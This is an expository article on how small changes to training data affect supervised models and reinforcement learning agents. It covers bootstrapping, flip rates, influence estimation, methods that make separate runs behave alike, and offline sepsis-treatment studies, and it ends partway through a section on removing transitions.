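# Sensitivity to small changes in the training data: from reinforcement learning to supervised prediction

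## What is changed in the training set and what is measured afterwards

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. To test how sensitive it is to them, someone makes a small change to the examples, trains the model again, and measures how differently it behaves. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, are used to seeing large differences after very slight changes to the training conditions. Models that help to decide on loans or read medical scans mostly use supervised learning, which trains them on a fixed collection of past cases, and it isn't obvious that they have the same problem.

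*Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) gives the example of a person in reasonable financial health whose car loan decision depends on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank and so ended up in the training data. Either decision may be correct, but nothing in the applicant's own file explains the difference, because the file is the same in both cases. The same problem arises if a hospital's model flags a patient's scan only because one other patient's scan was in the training data.

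A training-set perturbation is a small change to the data a model learns from, made by removing, adding, relabeling or altering examples. The term excludes changes to the inputs a trained model receives, though "brittle" can describe a model that is sensitive to either.

### Learning from a fixed dataset and learning by acting

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 past loans, each with the applicant's details and a label, repaid or not repaid. A neural network turns the details into a score using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program takes a small batch of loans and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's scores are from the labels. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch, usually going through the whole collection many times. This procedure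 is called stochastic gradient descent. After training, the weights are fixed, and the bank uses a cut-off to turn scores into decisions.

The 50,000 loans are a static dataset, meaning that they existed before training began and training does not change them. (A bank's refusals do affect its later records, since it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but that happens between one model and the next, not during a training run.) The random factors in training include the starting weights and the order of the batches, and a number called the random seed fixes all of them.

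In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards instead of labels. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, such as one game. Since a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, many methods also train a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) follows the usual notation, in which V is the value estimate and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for a little less.

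V has no labels to train on, so many methods compute its targets partly from V itself, which is called bootstrapping. After each step the program moves V(now) towards r + γV(next), where r is the reward just received. With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and V(next) = 10, the target is 10. If the network has overestimated V(next) by 2, the target is too high by 1.8, and the next update moves V(now) towards that inflated target. In the loan records, by contrast, a repaid loan counts as repaid whatever the network currently predicts.

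In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its data as it acts. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, such as a hospital's records of which treatments doctors chose and what followed. Offline learning can still bootstrap even though its dataset is static, so it is useful for testing whether sensitivity to small changes in the data comes from bootstrapping or from a changing dataset.

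### Four meanings of brittleness

People call a model brittle on at least four different grounds. For the bank they look like this:

- The training data change. The bank deletes one loan out of 50,000 and trains again.
- The random seed changes. The bank keeps all the loans and trains again from other starting weights, with the batches in another order.
- The settings change. The loans are the same, but the engineers pick a different learning rate or a bigger network.
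- The inputs change after training. Nobody retrains anything, and the finished model meets an applicant whose file looks unlike the ones it learned from.

Only deleting the loan changes the training set. Changing the random seed matters almost as much here, because it produces differences that are easy to mistake for the effect of the deletion.

Game-playing agents can be tested on changed inputs with HackAtari, a set of Atari games altered by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. In ordinary Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent's position. In one altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball travels towards the agent, which should make the game easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on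 such versions after 200 million frames of training on the original games, with no further training. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents tested, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. Human players with 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15.

Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 versions partly because most agents did badly on them, so ten in fifteen is not an estimate for altered games in general. Even with a representative sample, the drop wouldn't show how a slightly different training history would have changed the agent, because the agent's weights are the same before and after the game changes. An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), did train agents on some altered games and found that they could learn them. That changes the training, but a whole new version of the game is hardly a small change.

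### Why a new seed is also new data for an online agent

With the loan records, an experimenter can vary the seed and the data independently. This isn't possible with an online agent, because a new seed changes the initial policy, which leads to different actions and therefore different observations. Ten agents trained with different seeds also have ten different training sets. If their returns differ widely, some of the spread comes from the starting weights and some from the observations, and the returns alone don't separate the two.

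*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows the difficulty in a minimal setting, a game with two levers and two rounds. Each lever pays out with an unknown probability, and the learner's whole state is θ, its probability of pulling lever 1. In Rege's update rule, a payout of 1 from lever 1 raises the log-odds of θ by η/θ, where η is a step size.

As an invented example, let θ start at 0.5 with η = 0.5, and suppose the learner pulls lever 1 and wins. The log-odds go from 0 to 1, and θ goes from 0.50 to 0.73. Cancelling the update from that observation leaves θ at 0.50. There are two ways to calculate how this affects the learner after a second round. One, which Rege calls replay, keeps the second round exactly as it happened. If that was another win on lever 1, θ finishes at 0.84 with the first update and at 0.73 without it. The other way lets the altered learner play the second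 round itself. It then pulls lever 2 half the time instead of 27% of the time, so the record of that round may be different.

Rege shows with an example that replay can make an observation look helpful when its full effect, including the data it led to, was harmful, or the reverse. Replay and the full effect agree on what data come next once the later data no longer depend on the learner. This is always true of a static dataset, which is why seed effects and data effects can be separated there.

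### Flip rate, spread of return and systematic influence

Studies of reinforcement learning usually report the spread of return, which is how much the return varies between agents trained by the same procedure. For a model that makes decisions about separate cases, the flip rate is more informative. It is the share of test cases on which two trained models give different decisions. The spread of return compares agents only by their total reward, and two agents can earn the same total through quite different actions. A large spread of return and a small flip rate therefore do not show that supervised learning is more stable, because they measure different things.

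A flip rate on its own is also hard to interpret without a seed baseline, the flip rate between models trained on identical data with different seeds. And neither number isolates the contribution of a single record. For that, let D be the training data, z the record in question, s the seed, and f(x; D, s) the output for a person x of the model that results. The systematic influence of z on x is

E_s[f(x; D, s)] − E_s[f(x; D without z, s)]

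where E_s is the average over seeds. If f is a yes-or-no decision, with 1 for yes, each average is just the share of seeds under which the bank approves x. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, call the average over retrainings expected influence. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call the difference between the two averages mean influence. They treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The dataset determines the distribution, and the seed determines which model comes out of it.

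In an invented example, a bank tests its models on 10,000 people. Averaged over many pairs, two models that differ only in seed disagree on 600 of them, whether or not a certain record is in the training data. If the two models also differ in whether that record was included, they disagree on 610 on average. The seed baseline is therefore 6%, and the record adds 0.1 percentage points. With only one pair of each kind, a gap of ten would mean nothing, because a count near 600 would typically vary by about 24 from pair to pair even if predictions for different people flipped independently.

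To find how much influence those ten can include, let p be the share of seeds under which models trained on the full data approve a given person, and let q be the same share for models trained without the record. The record's systematic influence on that person's outcome is then p − q. Two models trained with independent seeds disagree about the person with probability 2p(1 − p) if both were trained with the record, 2q(1 − q) if neither was, and p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) if only one was. Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third gives (p − q)².

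In the example, the squared influence averages 10 in 10,000, or 0.001. A record would produce this average if it settled the outcome for ten people and had no effect on anyone else, or if it moved everyone's chance of approval by about 3 percentage points. These situations are very different for the people concerned, but the flip rates are the same in both.

To find out which it is, an investigator has to estimate p and q for each person, which requires training many models. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed for a single record grows at least in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation the investigator will accept. For a borderline applicant with p near a half, a σ of one percentage point requires about 5,000 models trained with the record and 5,000 without it.

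### What a single comparison with a fixed seed can show

Leave-one-out retraining with a fixed seed is the alternative that takes less compute. It means training one model with the record and one without it, then comparing the two. Suppose the bank does this with seed 7 and 600 decisions flip.

If the seed is fixed and the computer repeats its arithmetic identically, the two runs differ only in the deleted record, so the deletion caused all 600 changes. If the bank had trained without that record, 600 people would have received a different answer. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use the term single-model attribution for the question about one particular trained model, and they separate it from the question of what a training procedure does on average. The single-model question has an exact answer when the seed is fixed.

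The bank can't conclude that the record influences 600 decisions, because changing the seed without touching the data also flips 600. A deletion alters some of the early updates, and if training amplifies that small difference, the second model may end up as far from the first as one trained with a new seed would. With seed 8, the flips might fall on other people, or on the same people in the other direction. Deleting some other record might also flip 600. In the invented example, nearly all of this cancels out in the average, leaving the excess of ten.

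Deleting training data does not always have the same kind of effect as changing the random seed. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the seed fixed and removed random 1% subsets of a small image classifier's training images. Their method's predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. However, they used training procedures in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and they note that many standard procedures are not smooth.

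Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often the effect of a single training example stands out from the noise. They retrained small networks repeatedly with and without single images and ran a significance test for every pair of training image and test image. With random starting weights, the p-values averaged 0.33 on a set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 on 500 colour photographs. If no image had any influence, a well-calibrated test would average 0.5. Only a few pairs stood out consistently. The p-values are rough, because the samples included several checkpoints from the same run. Still, one image out of 150 ought to have more influence than one loan out of 50,000, so I would not expect the loan's effect to be easier to detect.

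Averaging over seeds can hide a training point's effect on the spread of predictions. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary far more. In a related approach, *f-INE* (2025) defines influence through a hypothesis test between two distributions, one estimated with the record in the training data and one without it.

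### Stable averages and stable decisions

Suppose two of the bank's models are each correct for 9,000 of the 10,000 people but disagree on 600. Exactly one model is right on each of those 600, and because the models are equally accurate, each is right on 300. Comparing their accuracy would show no difference, even though the answer for 600 people depends on which model the bank uses. Researchers call the existence of such equally accurate but conflicting models predictive multiplicity.

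Evidence that average performance is stable therefore does not show that individual decisions are stable, or vice versa. Even measures designed to detect sensitivity to single records can miss unstable decisions. Leave-one-out stability, an older notion from learning theory, averages how much the error on a person's case changes when that person's record is removed from the training set. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* constructs a toy learning rule with three data points that is perfectly stable by this measure, even though the prediction for every point can still flip when a different point is removed.

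## How a reinforcement learning agent magnifies a small change through the data it collects

An online agent's actions produce its training data, so deleting one record can change every record the agent collects afterwards. By contrast, deleting one of the bank's 50,000 loans leaves the other 49,999 unchanged.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used online method, trains in rounds. In each round, the agent acts under its current policy for a fixed number of steps and records the situation, action, reward and advantage estimate for each step. The advantage estimate is a guess at how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that situation. The training program works through the records in small batches, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. The agent then uses the updated policy to collect new records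 for the next round.

Suppose a fault in the first round changes the reward for one action from 1 to 0. The advantage estimates for that action and the actions that led up to it come out too low, so the updates make those actions slightly less likely than they should be. In the second round, the agent sometimes takes a different action where it would have taken one of these. Each action affects the situations that follow, so the rest of that episode may differ too. One changed reward in the first round may therefore change hundreds of records in the second, and the third round starts from a policy trained on those records.

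In the PPO experiments described below, a round lasts 8,192 steps and a whole run lasts 10 million, so a fault in the first round has about 1,200 further rounds in which to grow or die out. The fault may die out if the agent learns the same good policy anyway, because the agent's later data will then look much as they would have without it.

### A choice between two options

In a very simple case, one changed reward can determine what data an agent collects from then on. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between option A, which pays 1 with probability 0.6, and option B, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. It tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing A if the averages are equal. B's first reward is 1.

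If A's first reward is also 1, both averages start at 1, and the agent moves back and forth for a while as they drop. It has at least a 56% chance of settling on A for good. (That is 1 − (0.4/0.6)², the chance that A's average never falls below a half. B's average is certain to fall below a half at some point if the agent keeps choosing B.)

If A's first reward is changed to 0, A's average becomes 0, while B's average always stays above 0 because its first reward was 1. The agent therefore never tries A again and earns about 0.5 per round, when it could have earned 0.6.

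By contrast, a static log might hold 1,000 trials of each option, in which A gave a reward of 1 in 600 trials and B in 500. Changing one of A's rewards from 1 to 0 lowers its average from 0.600 to 0.599, and A still looks better. It would take 100 such changes to make the averages equal.

Part of this contrast comes from sample size. In a static log with only one trial of each option, changing A's reward would also flip the choice. But in the loop, the agent then stops choosing A, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct its mistake. After 1,000 more rounds, it has 1,001 trials of B and still only one of A. The replay calculation that Rege describes would not capture this effect, because it keeps the later data unchanged. If the agent had chosen A in the 1,000 later rounds of the original run, replay would put the effect of the changed reward at about 0.001, the same as in the static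 log.

Exploration corrects this problem. An agent that picked an option at random in one round out of ten would try A about 50 times in every 1,000 rounds, and A's average would soon approach 0.6. Deep reinforcement learning methods all explore in some way, so the two-option agent is an extreme case. Experiments are needed to show how closely real agents resemble it.

### How widely trained agents differ

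*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) notes that small changes in the starting weights, the order of the data or the randomness of the environment can lead to policies of very different quality. It cites earlier work for this observation, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018), a common reference on this long-standing concern.

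Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the differences on 59 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. They trained agents with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard method. Each task had 100 runs that differed only in the seed. They scored each run by its average return over all training episodes.

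Their measure of spread takes the scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 100 runs, subtracts one from the other, and divides by the range of returns for the task. On 48 of the tasks the range is 0 to 1,000. If the 5th percentile is 200 and the 95th is 900, the spread is 70%. (For the other 11 tasks they used the lowest and highest returns that turned up in their experiments.)

They chose percentiles because the scores often don't follow a bell curve. On pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed with returns near 0, while the rest clustered at higher returns. A band of one standard deviation either side of the mean excludes the failed runs. In a test for normality, only about 32% of the results for PPO and SAC were compatible with a bell curve.

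Many reinforcement learning papers report the standard error of the mean or a confidence interval instead. Both shrink as the number of runs grows, however much the runs differ. With 100 runs, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a graph can show a thin band around the average even when the method fails in almost a third of runs.

Tanaka and Mahmood also tested two methods that plan with a learned model of the environment, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, and two methods for Atari games, DQN and Rainbow. The average spreads were as follows:

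| Method | Tasks averaged | Spread over the whole run | Spread at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 control tasks | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 21 control tasks | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 21 control tasks | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 control tasks | 18% | 17% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 17% | 24% |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 14% | 21% |

The end of training here means the last 100,000 steps for the control tasks and the last 500,000 for Atari. The table includes the 21 control tasks on which every method's 95th-percentile run scored at least 200. Tanaka and Mahmood left out another 27 because agents that all fail have similar scores, which makes a bad method look consistent. TD-MPC has the lowest spread in the table, but even its 95th-percentile run scored below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks with a fixed range.

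### The comparison with supervised learning

For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood trained supervised networks, again with 100 seeds each. A small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a larger one, ResNet-18, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A third network learned to find objects in photographs. Each run went through its training data 200 times. For the first two tasks, they also ran a version that cut the learning rate to a tenth halfway through.

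The largest spread in any of these experiments was 5%, and no run failed. The accuracy curves for different seeds nearly overlapped, though the test loss on CIFAR-10 varied more. Tanaka and Mahmood use 5% as a rough standard for an acceptable spread, and TD-MPC's average spread is more than twice that.

For PPO, SAC and both Atari methods, the spread was larger at the end of training than over the whole run, so the gap between the agents and the supervised models isn't explained by scoring the agents over the whole of training. That method gives a low score to an agent that learns late, even if it ends up as good as the rest, and the supervised scores have no such penalty.

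The seeds are a bigger problem for the comparison. All 100 MNIST networks learned from the same images, while each pendulum agent learned from its own data, so the agents' spread includes the effect of different data. That spread is the right measure of how much online agents vary in practice. But neither half of the experiment altered a training record, and the supervised half in particular doesn't show what would happen if someone did.

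The choice of tasks also affects how much the results vary. A classifier that gets nearly every digit right has little room to vary, whereas PPO used the same settings on all 59 control tasks and hardly learned some of them. Results on a harder supervised task with less suitable settings might vary more.

Finally, these are all averages, and a spread of 5% or less in accuracy is compatible with a high flip rate.

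Some of the agents' spread depends on the network as well as the loop. Tanaka and Mahmood added normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network from becoming too large or too small, without changing the tasks or how the agents collected data. This either narrowed the spread or improved the typical score for PPO, but for SAC the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. Deep networks can amplify small differences during training even on fixed data, and in an online agent those differences then affect the data it collects.

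### What a single record does

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of single records within one round of PPO. The records are already fixed during a round, so the agent is learning from something like a static dataset. Each time an update used a record, they compared the direction in which the record pushed the weights with the direction that would raise the agent's estimated return. The record's score is the sum of these comparisons over the round, positive if the record helped and negative if it did harm.

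The most harmful records had badly wrong advantage estimates. Hu and colleagues checked this in FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. They played on many times from the same situation and action to get a better estimate of the advantage. Many of the harmful records turned out to have the wrong sign, so that a bad move counted as a good one. The game had reported every reward correctly, and the error came from the agent's own estimates of value. (An agent that learns from a fixed log can make the same kind of error.)

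The records that matter most also change as training goes on. In a simulated driving task, Hu and colleagues followed an agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later they came from situations similar to the one in question, and by the end most records had influence scores close to zero.

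This method ignores a record's effect on the data the agent collects later. Hu and colleagues warned that scores that leave out this effect would be far off, and that the errors might compound exponentially from round to round. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that happens.

They define a record's influence as the change in the final policy's estimated return if the training program skips the record in one batch and then carries on, with the agent collecting whatever data its altered policy leads to. They call this quantity RL-LOO, for leave-one-out. It includes everything that Rege's replay omits. Since retraining for every record would cost too much, they estimate it by following a small difference in the weights through training. Call the difference Δ. Skipping the record produces an initial Δ, which depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the record would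 have pushed the weights. From the next round on, each update changes it like this:

Δ(after the update) = A · Δ(before the update) + B · Δ(at the start of the round)

A describes how an update stretches or shrinks an existing difference in the weights when the data stay the same. Liu and colleagues call this the optimisation effect, which also occurs in supervised learning. B describes the sampling effect, which is specific to online learning and arises because a policy that is different at the start of a round collects different data.

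An example with invented numbers shows why the second term, the sampling effect, could matter. Suppose the optimisation effect alone multiplies the difference by 0.95 each round. After 50 rounds, about 8% of the difference is left. If the sampling effect adds 0.10 to this factor, the factor becomes 1.05, and after 50 rounds the difference is about 11 times its original size.

In the first experiments, including the sampling effect made almost no difference to the accuracy of the predictions. Liu and colleagues trained PPO for two rounds on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each of 100 random sets of 4,096 records, they retrained the agent 32 times without that set, letting it collect new data. On Ant, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.191 with the actual changes when they included only the optimisation effect, and 0.192 when they included both effects. On HalfCheetah,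 the correlation was 0.218 either way. A simpler score, of the type that Hu and colleagues used, had a correlation of 0.055 on Ant and 0.138 on HalfCheetah.

In FrozenLake, by contrast, Liu and colleagues left out single records, again over two rounds, and including the sampling effect raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69. The first figure has a standard error of 0.16, so the improvement could be partly luck. But it fits their measurements of the training process. The learning rate was 50 times as high as for the robots and the loss was much less curved, and both should make the sampling effect relatively more important.

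The robot results are evidence against the view that the effect on later data always dominates. But in two rounds an altered agent collects new data only once, and a contribution too small to notice after one round could still add up over 1,200 rounds. Correlations of about 0.2 also leave most of the variation between the removed sets unexplained. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the sampling effect can accumulate relative to the optimisation effect. In favourable conditions, this limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof requires a learning rate that falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the skipped record, which rules out a constant growth factor like the one in the invented example. They do not determine when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

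They removed thousands of records at a time because removing a single record often changed the final policy so little that the differences between retraining runs hid the effect. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem with single images in supervised learning. In the two-option example, one reward decides everything when the agent has only two records, whereas a PPO agent has thousands per round.

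A record's apparent effect also depends on how long one follows it. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful in the short term but helped the agent in the long run.

Removing carefully chosen records has a much larger effect than removing random ones. Liu and colleagues built a training method, RINSE, that runs PPO for up to five rounds, scores all the records, then returns to the start of those rounds and retrains without the most harmful records. On most of their tasks it discarded up to 10% of the records. Across six tasks it needed on average more than 40% less data than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. On Ant the best average return rose from 734 to 1,643, though the second figure is rough because there were only three seeds and the standard error was 409. On FrozenLake ordinary PPO already scored 0.99, so there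 was almost no room for improvement. What an agent learns can therefore depend heavily on a minority of its records, even though the effect of a typical single record is hard to detect.

### Making separate runs behave alike

Hussing and colleagues compare what agents do instead of how much reward they earn. For the situations that independently trained agents visit, they calculate how likely each agent is to take each action, then average the differences over all pairs of agents. They measure each difference with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and has no upper limit. The average divergence is the nearest equivalent here to a flip rate.

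They then look at how the agent turns value estimates into actions. In the type of method they study, a network called a critic estimates Q, the expected return from taking a given action in a given situation. In the idealised version, the policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The temperature α sets how strongly the policy prefers the action with the highest estimate. When α is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes that action, like the agent in the two-option example, and when α is high, it chooses almost at random.

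If two agents' estimates for each action in a situation differ by at most d, the KL divergence between their policies in that situation is at most 2d/α. This divergence is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. The logarithm is the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the two estimates divided by α, which is at most d/α. The second comes from scaling each agent's probabilities to add up to 1, and it is also at most d/α. The logarithm is therefore at most 2d/α, and so is its average. Setting α to at least d/κ keeps the divergence at or below 2κ.

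For example, suppose one agent estimates 10 for turning left and 9.5 for turning right, and the other reverses these estimates, so d is 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the first agent turns left 99.3% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time, and the divergence is 4.9. At a temperature of 5, they turn left 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, and the divergence is 0.005. A 5% disagreement about the value of an action can therefore produce opposite or nearly identical behaviour, depending on the temperature.

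The bound applies to one situation at one moment, so it doesn't limit how far d can grow as two agents collect different data. Hussing and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge if two runs share a temperature based on their current disagreement, but separate runs can't normally see each other's estimates.

Their practical method, Q-value expectile disagreement (QED), gets around this by using the gap between two critics within one run in place of the gap between runs. Agents of this type usually train two critics side by side already, to guard against overestimating values. In each situation, QED samples eight actions from the policy, takes a value towards the upper end of the eight gaps, and sets the temperature in proportion to it, so the temperature comes down as the critics converge. The temperature has a fixed upper limit and a lower limit that SAC's standard tuning procedure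 adjusts during training.

Across 18 control tasks, the gap between the two critics early in training predicted how much the value estimates differed between seeds well, with an R² of 0.77. The gap is an imperfect substitute for comparing runs because both critics learn from the same data, so it can't directly reflect what another run would have encountered. Hussing and colleagues argue that if the policies start out close, they collect similar data, which keeps them close. In that case, the loop described earlier preserves a similarity instead of magnifying a difference.

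Raising the temperature everywhere doesn't work. A policy that acts more randomly takes more actions for which the critic has little or no data, and the critic then trains on its own inaccurate estimates of their value. In a toy problem with data on only 30% of the action range, an agent with the temperature α set to 0.1 learned a good action. With α at 0.15, its value estimates diverged and it shifted to actions that gave almost no reward.

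Hussing and colleagues tested QED with ten seeds on each of the 18 tasks. They added it to a version of SAC with normalisation and to MAD-SAC, a variant that also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the environment. In both cases the divergence between runs fell by about two orders of magnitude.

The KL divergence between two policies can fall just because both act more randomly. If two agents' actions follow bell curves of equal width, making both curves ten times as wide cuts the divergence a hundredfold even if their centres don't move. So Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the actions that different MAD-SAC agents took over 100 steps, and QED reduced that considerably too. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, three ordinary agents started differently, one with a small hop, one by walking and one with a medium-sized hop, while three agents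 trained with QED all started with the same wide jump.

The variation in MAD-SAC's return also fell, by up to 50%. Hussing and colleagues measured it by the width of a confidence interval, the kind of measure Tanaka and Mahmood warn against, but a narrower interval does point to less variation when the number of runs is fixed, here at ten. SAC showed no such improvement because some of its runs became unstable and failed.

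The runs in these experiments differ in their seeds, so they don't directly show how QED changes the effect of altering a record. If the alteration mainly causes a small shift in the value estimates, a higher temperature should weaken its effect on the agent's actions in the same way.

At the setting that made runs most alike, MAD-SAC lost about 5% of its return and SAC lost more than 10%. Agents also needed more training because they kept exploring until their critics agreed. Weaker settings largely removed the loss of return, but the runs were less alike. On tasks with many joints to control, the divergence often stayed above 1, which Hussing and colleagues regard as an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps.

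## Reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset

An offline agent learns from a fixed log, so there is no feedback loop between its behavior and its training data, though it may still bootstrap. If small changes to the log also produce very different agents, the feedback loop can't be the only cause of brittleness in reinforcement learning.

### How an error spreads from a rare action

A log consists of transitions. Each transition records a situation s, the action a that someone took there, the reward r and the next situation s′. Q-learning, a common method, goes through the transitions and makes this update for each one:

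Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q is the estimated return and γ is the discount factor, as before, and η is the step size. The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, so the estimate moves towards a target in which the agent takes the action with the highest current estimate in the next situation, even if the person in the log did something else.

In an invented example, a hospital's log covers 1,000 patients whose doctors chose drugs at the first decision, continued them at the second and picked a dose at the third. The doctors gave 999 of them the standard dose, with a reward of 10 each. The other patient received a high dose and did unusually well, with a reward of 20, although the average reward for a high dose would be only 5. The log also covers patients who had an operation at the first decision, which ended their treatment with an average reward of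 9. All other rewards are 0, γ is 0.9, and the estimates start at 0 and are updated until they stop changing.

| Estimate | With the high-dose record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Third decision, standard dose | 10 | 10 |
| Third decision, high dose | 20 | 0 |
| Second decision, continue drugs | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| First decision, drugs | 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| First decision, operation | 9 | 9 |

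Deleting one patient's record changes the first recommendation for everybody from drugs to an operation. (The operation is in fact the better choice, since drugs followed by the standard dose are worth only 8.1.)

Bootstrapping carries the error back to the first decision, but the error is large only because the maximum gives a single record the weight of all 1,000. If the target used the average over the doses that the doctors gave, the third decision would be worth 10.01 instead of 20. Drugs would then be worth 8.108 with the record and 8.1 without it, and the operation would have the higher value either way. A supervised model that predicted each patient's discounted return from the first decision would give the same figures.

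Discounting shrinks the error at each step, but often only slightly. With a γ of 0.99 and hourly decisions, nearly half of an error remains after 72 hours.

A neural network makes this worse because it extrapolates from records that look similar to estimate the value of actions that nobody took. With many actions to choose from, some of these estimates will be too high by chance, and taking the maximum tends to select those actions. An online agent would try the overrated action and lower its estimate of that action's value, but an offline agent can't test it.

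Some offline methods therefore restrict the maximum to actions that are common enough in the log. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) first estimates how likely the people in the log were to take each action, and ignores any action below a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, BCQ would ignore the high dose in the example, so deleting its record would change nothing. One record could still determine whether BCQ considers an action close to the threshold.

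### Treatment policies for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors keep up a patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but the right doses are controversial. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained agents on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The agents used a deep version of Q-learning and chose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Lu and colleagues varied the agent's design and compared how often each version recommended each combination for the test patients.

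With time steps of four hours instead of one, the agent recommended vasopressors 40% more often and fluids alone 34% less often. When it was rewarded for long-term outcomes instead of short-term changes in the risk of death, it recommended high doses of fluids more often, and one version recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. It also recommended more fluids when the network that summarises a patient's history was replaced with a very similar type, although there is no clinical reason to prefer either type.

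When Lu and colleagues left past treatments out of the patient's description, the agent recommended vasopressors at every time point, which would obviously be harmful. A plausible explanation is that the agent had no record of how much treatment a patient had already received, so it missed the dangers that build up with each dose and overestimated the value of further treatment.

Changing only the seed had little effect on the fluid recommendations but a considerable effect on the vasopressor recommendations. The policies from different seeds had similar estimated values, so there was no reason to prefer one based on those estimates. This is another example of predictive multiplicity, with treatment policies instead of loan models. The policies varied more between seeds when the reward was long-term. Value estimates for early decisions then depend on more bootstrapped steps, which might magnify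 small differences. But Lu and colleagues also trained those agents for only 15,000 steps instead of 100,000, so it's unclear which change caused the extra variation.

These figures are totals over all patients and hours, so they can understate how many individual recommendations changed. If one agent recommends vasopressors in 50% of cases and another in 70%, they disagree in at least 20% of cases and possibly in as many as 80%. On the other hand, Lu and colleagues mostly compared the best of five seeds for each design, so some of the differences between designs may be due to the seeds.

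Most research on sepsis kept the four-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. They used BCQ with two models of what clinicians tend to do. One looks up the most similar cases in the data, and the other is a neural network that trains alongside the agent. They scored each policy by its estimated survival rate. The clinicians' rate was 94.09%.

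With the look-up model, the time step sometimes made almost no difference. On test data in four-hour steps, the policies trained with steps of one, two and four hours scored 94.87, 94.87 and 94.92. With the neural network, the scores were 96.44, 95.43 and 94.01. On one-hour data, however, the look-up policies ranged from 93.33 to 97.58, with confidence intervals several points wide. Across all combinations and two ways of scoring, 7 of the 32 scores for look-up policies and 12 of the 32 for network policies were below the clinicians'. Sun and Tang concluded that steps of one or two hours with the look-up model gave the best and most stable results overall. But the main scoring method also used the look-up model, which may have favoured the policies trained with it.

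Those scores depend on a small number of patients. The scoring method gives more weight to stays in which the doctors acted as the new policy would have. On one-hour data, the look-up policies had effective sample sizes of 26 to 50, out of about 2,750 stays in the test set. Removing a few heavily weighted patients might therefore change which policy scores best.

Both studies vary design choices and seeds, which differs from removing patients. Changing the time step does alter the data, but it alters every record in the log.

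### Removing transitions and trajectories

In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) calculated how much the estimated value of a fixed treatment policy changes when a single transition is removed from the log. Their method estimates the value of an action in a given situation by averaging the bootstrapped targets of similar transitions. Each target uses the action the policy would take next, so it contains no maximum over actions.

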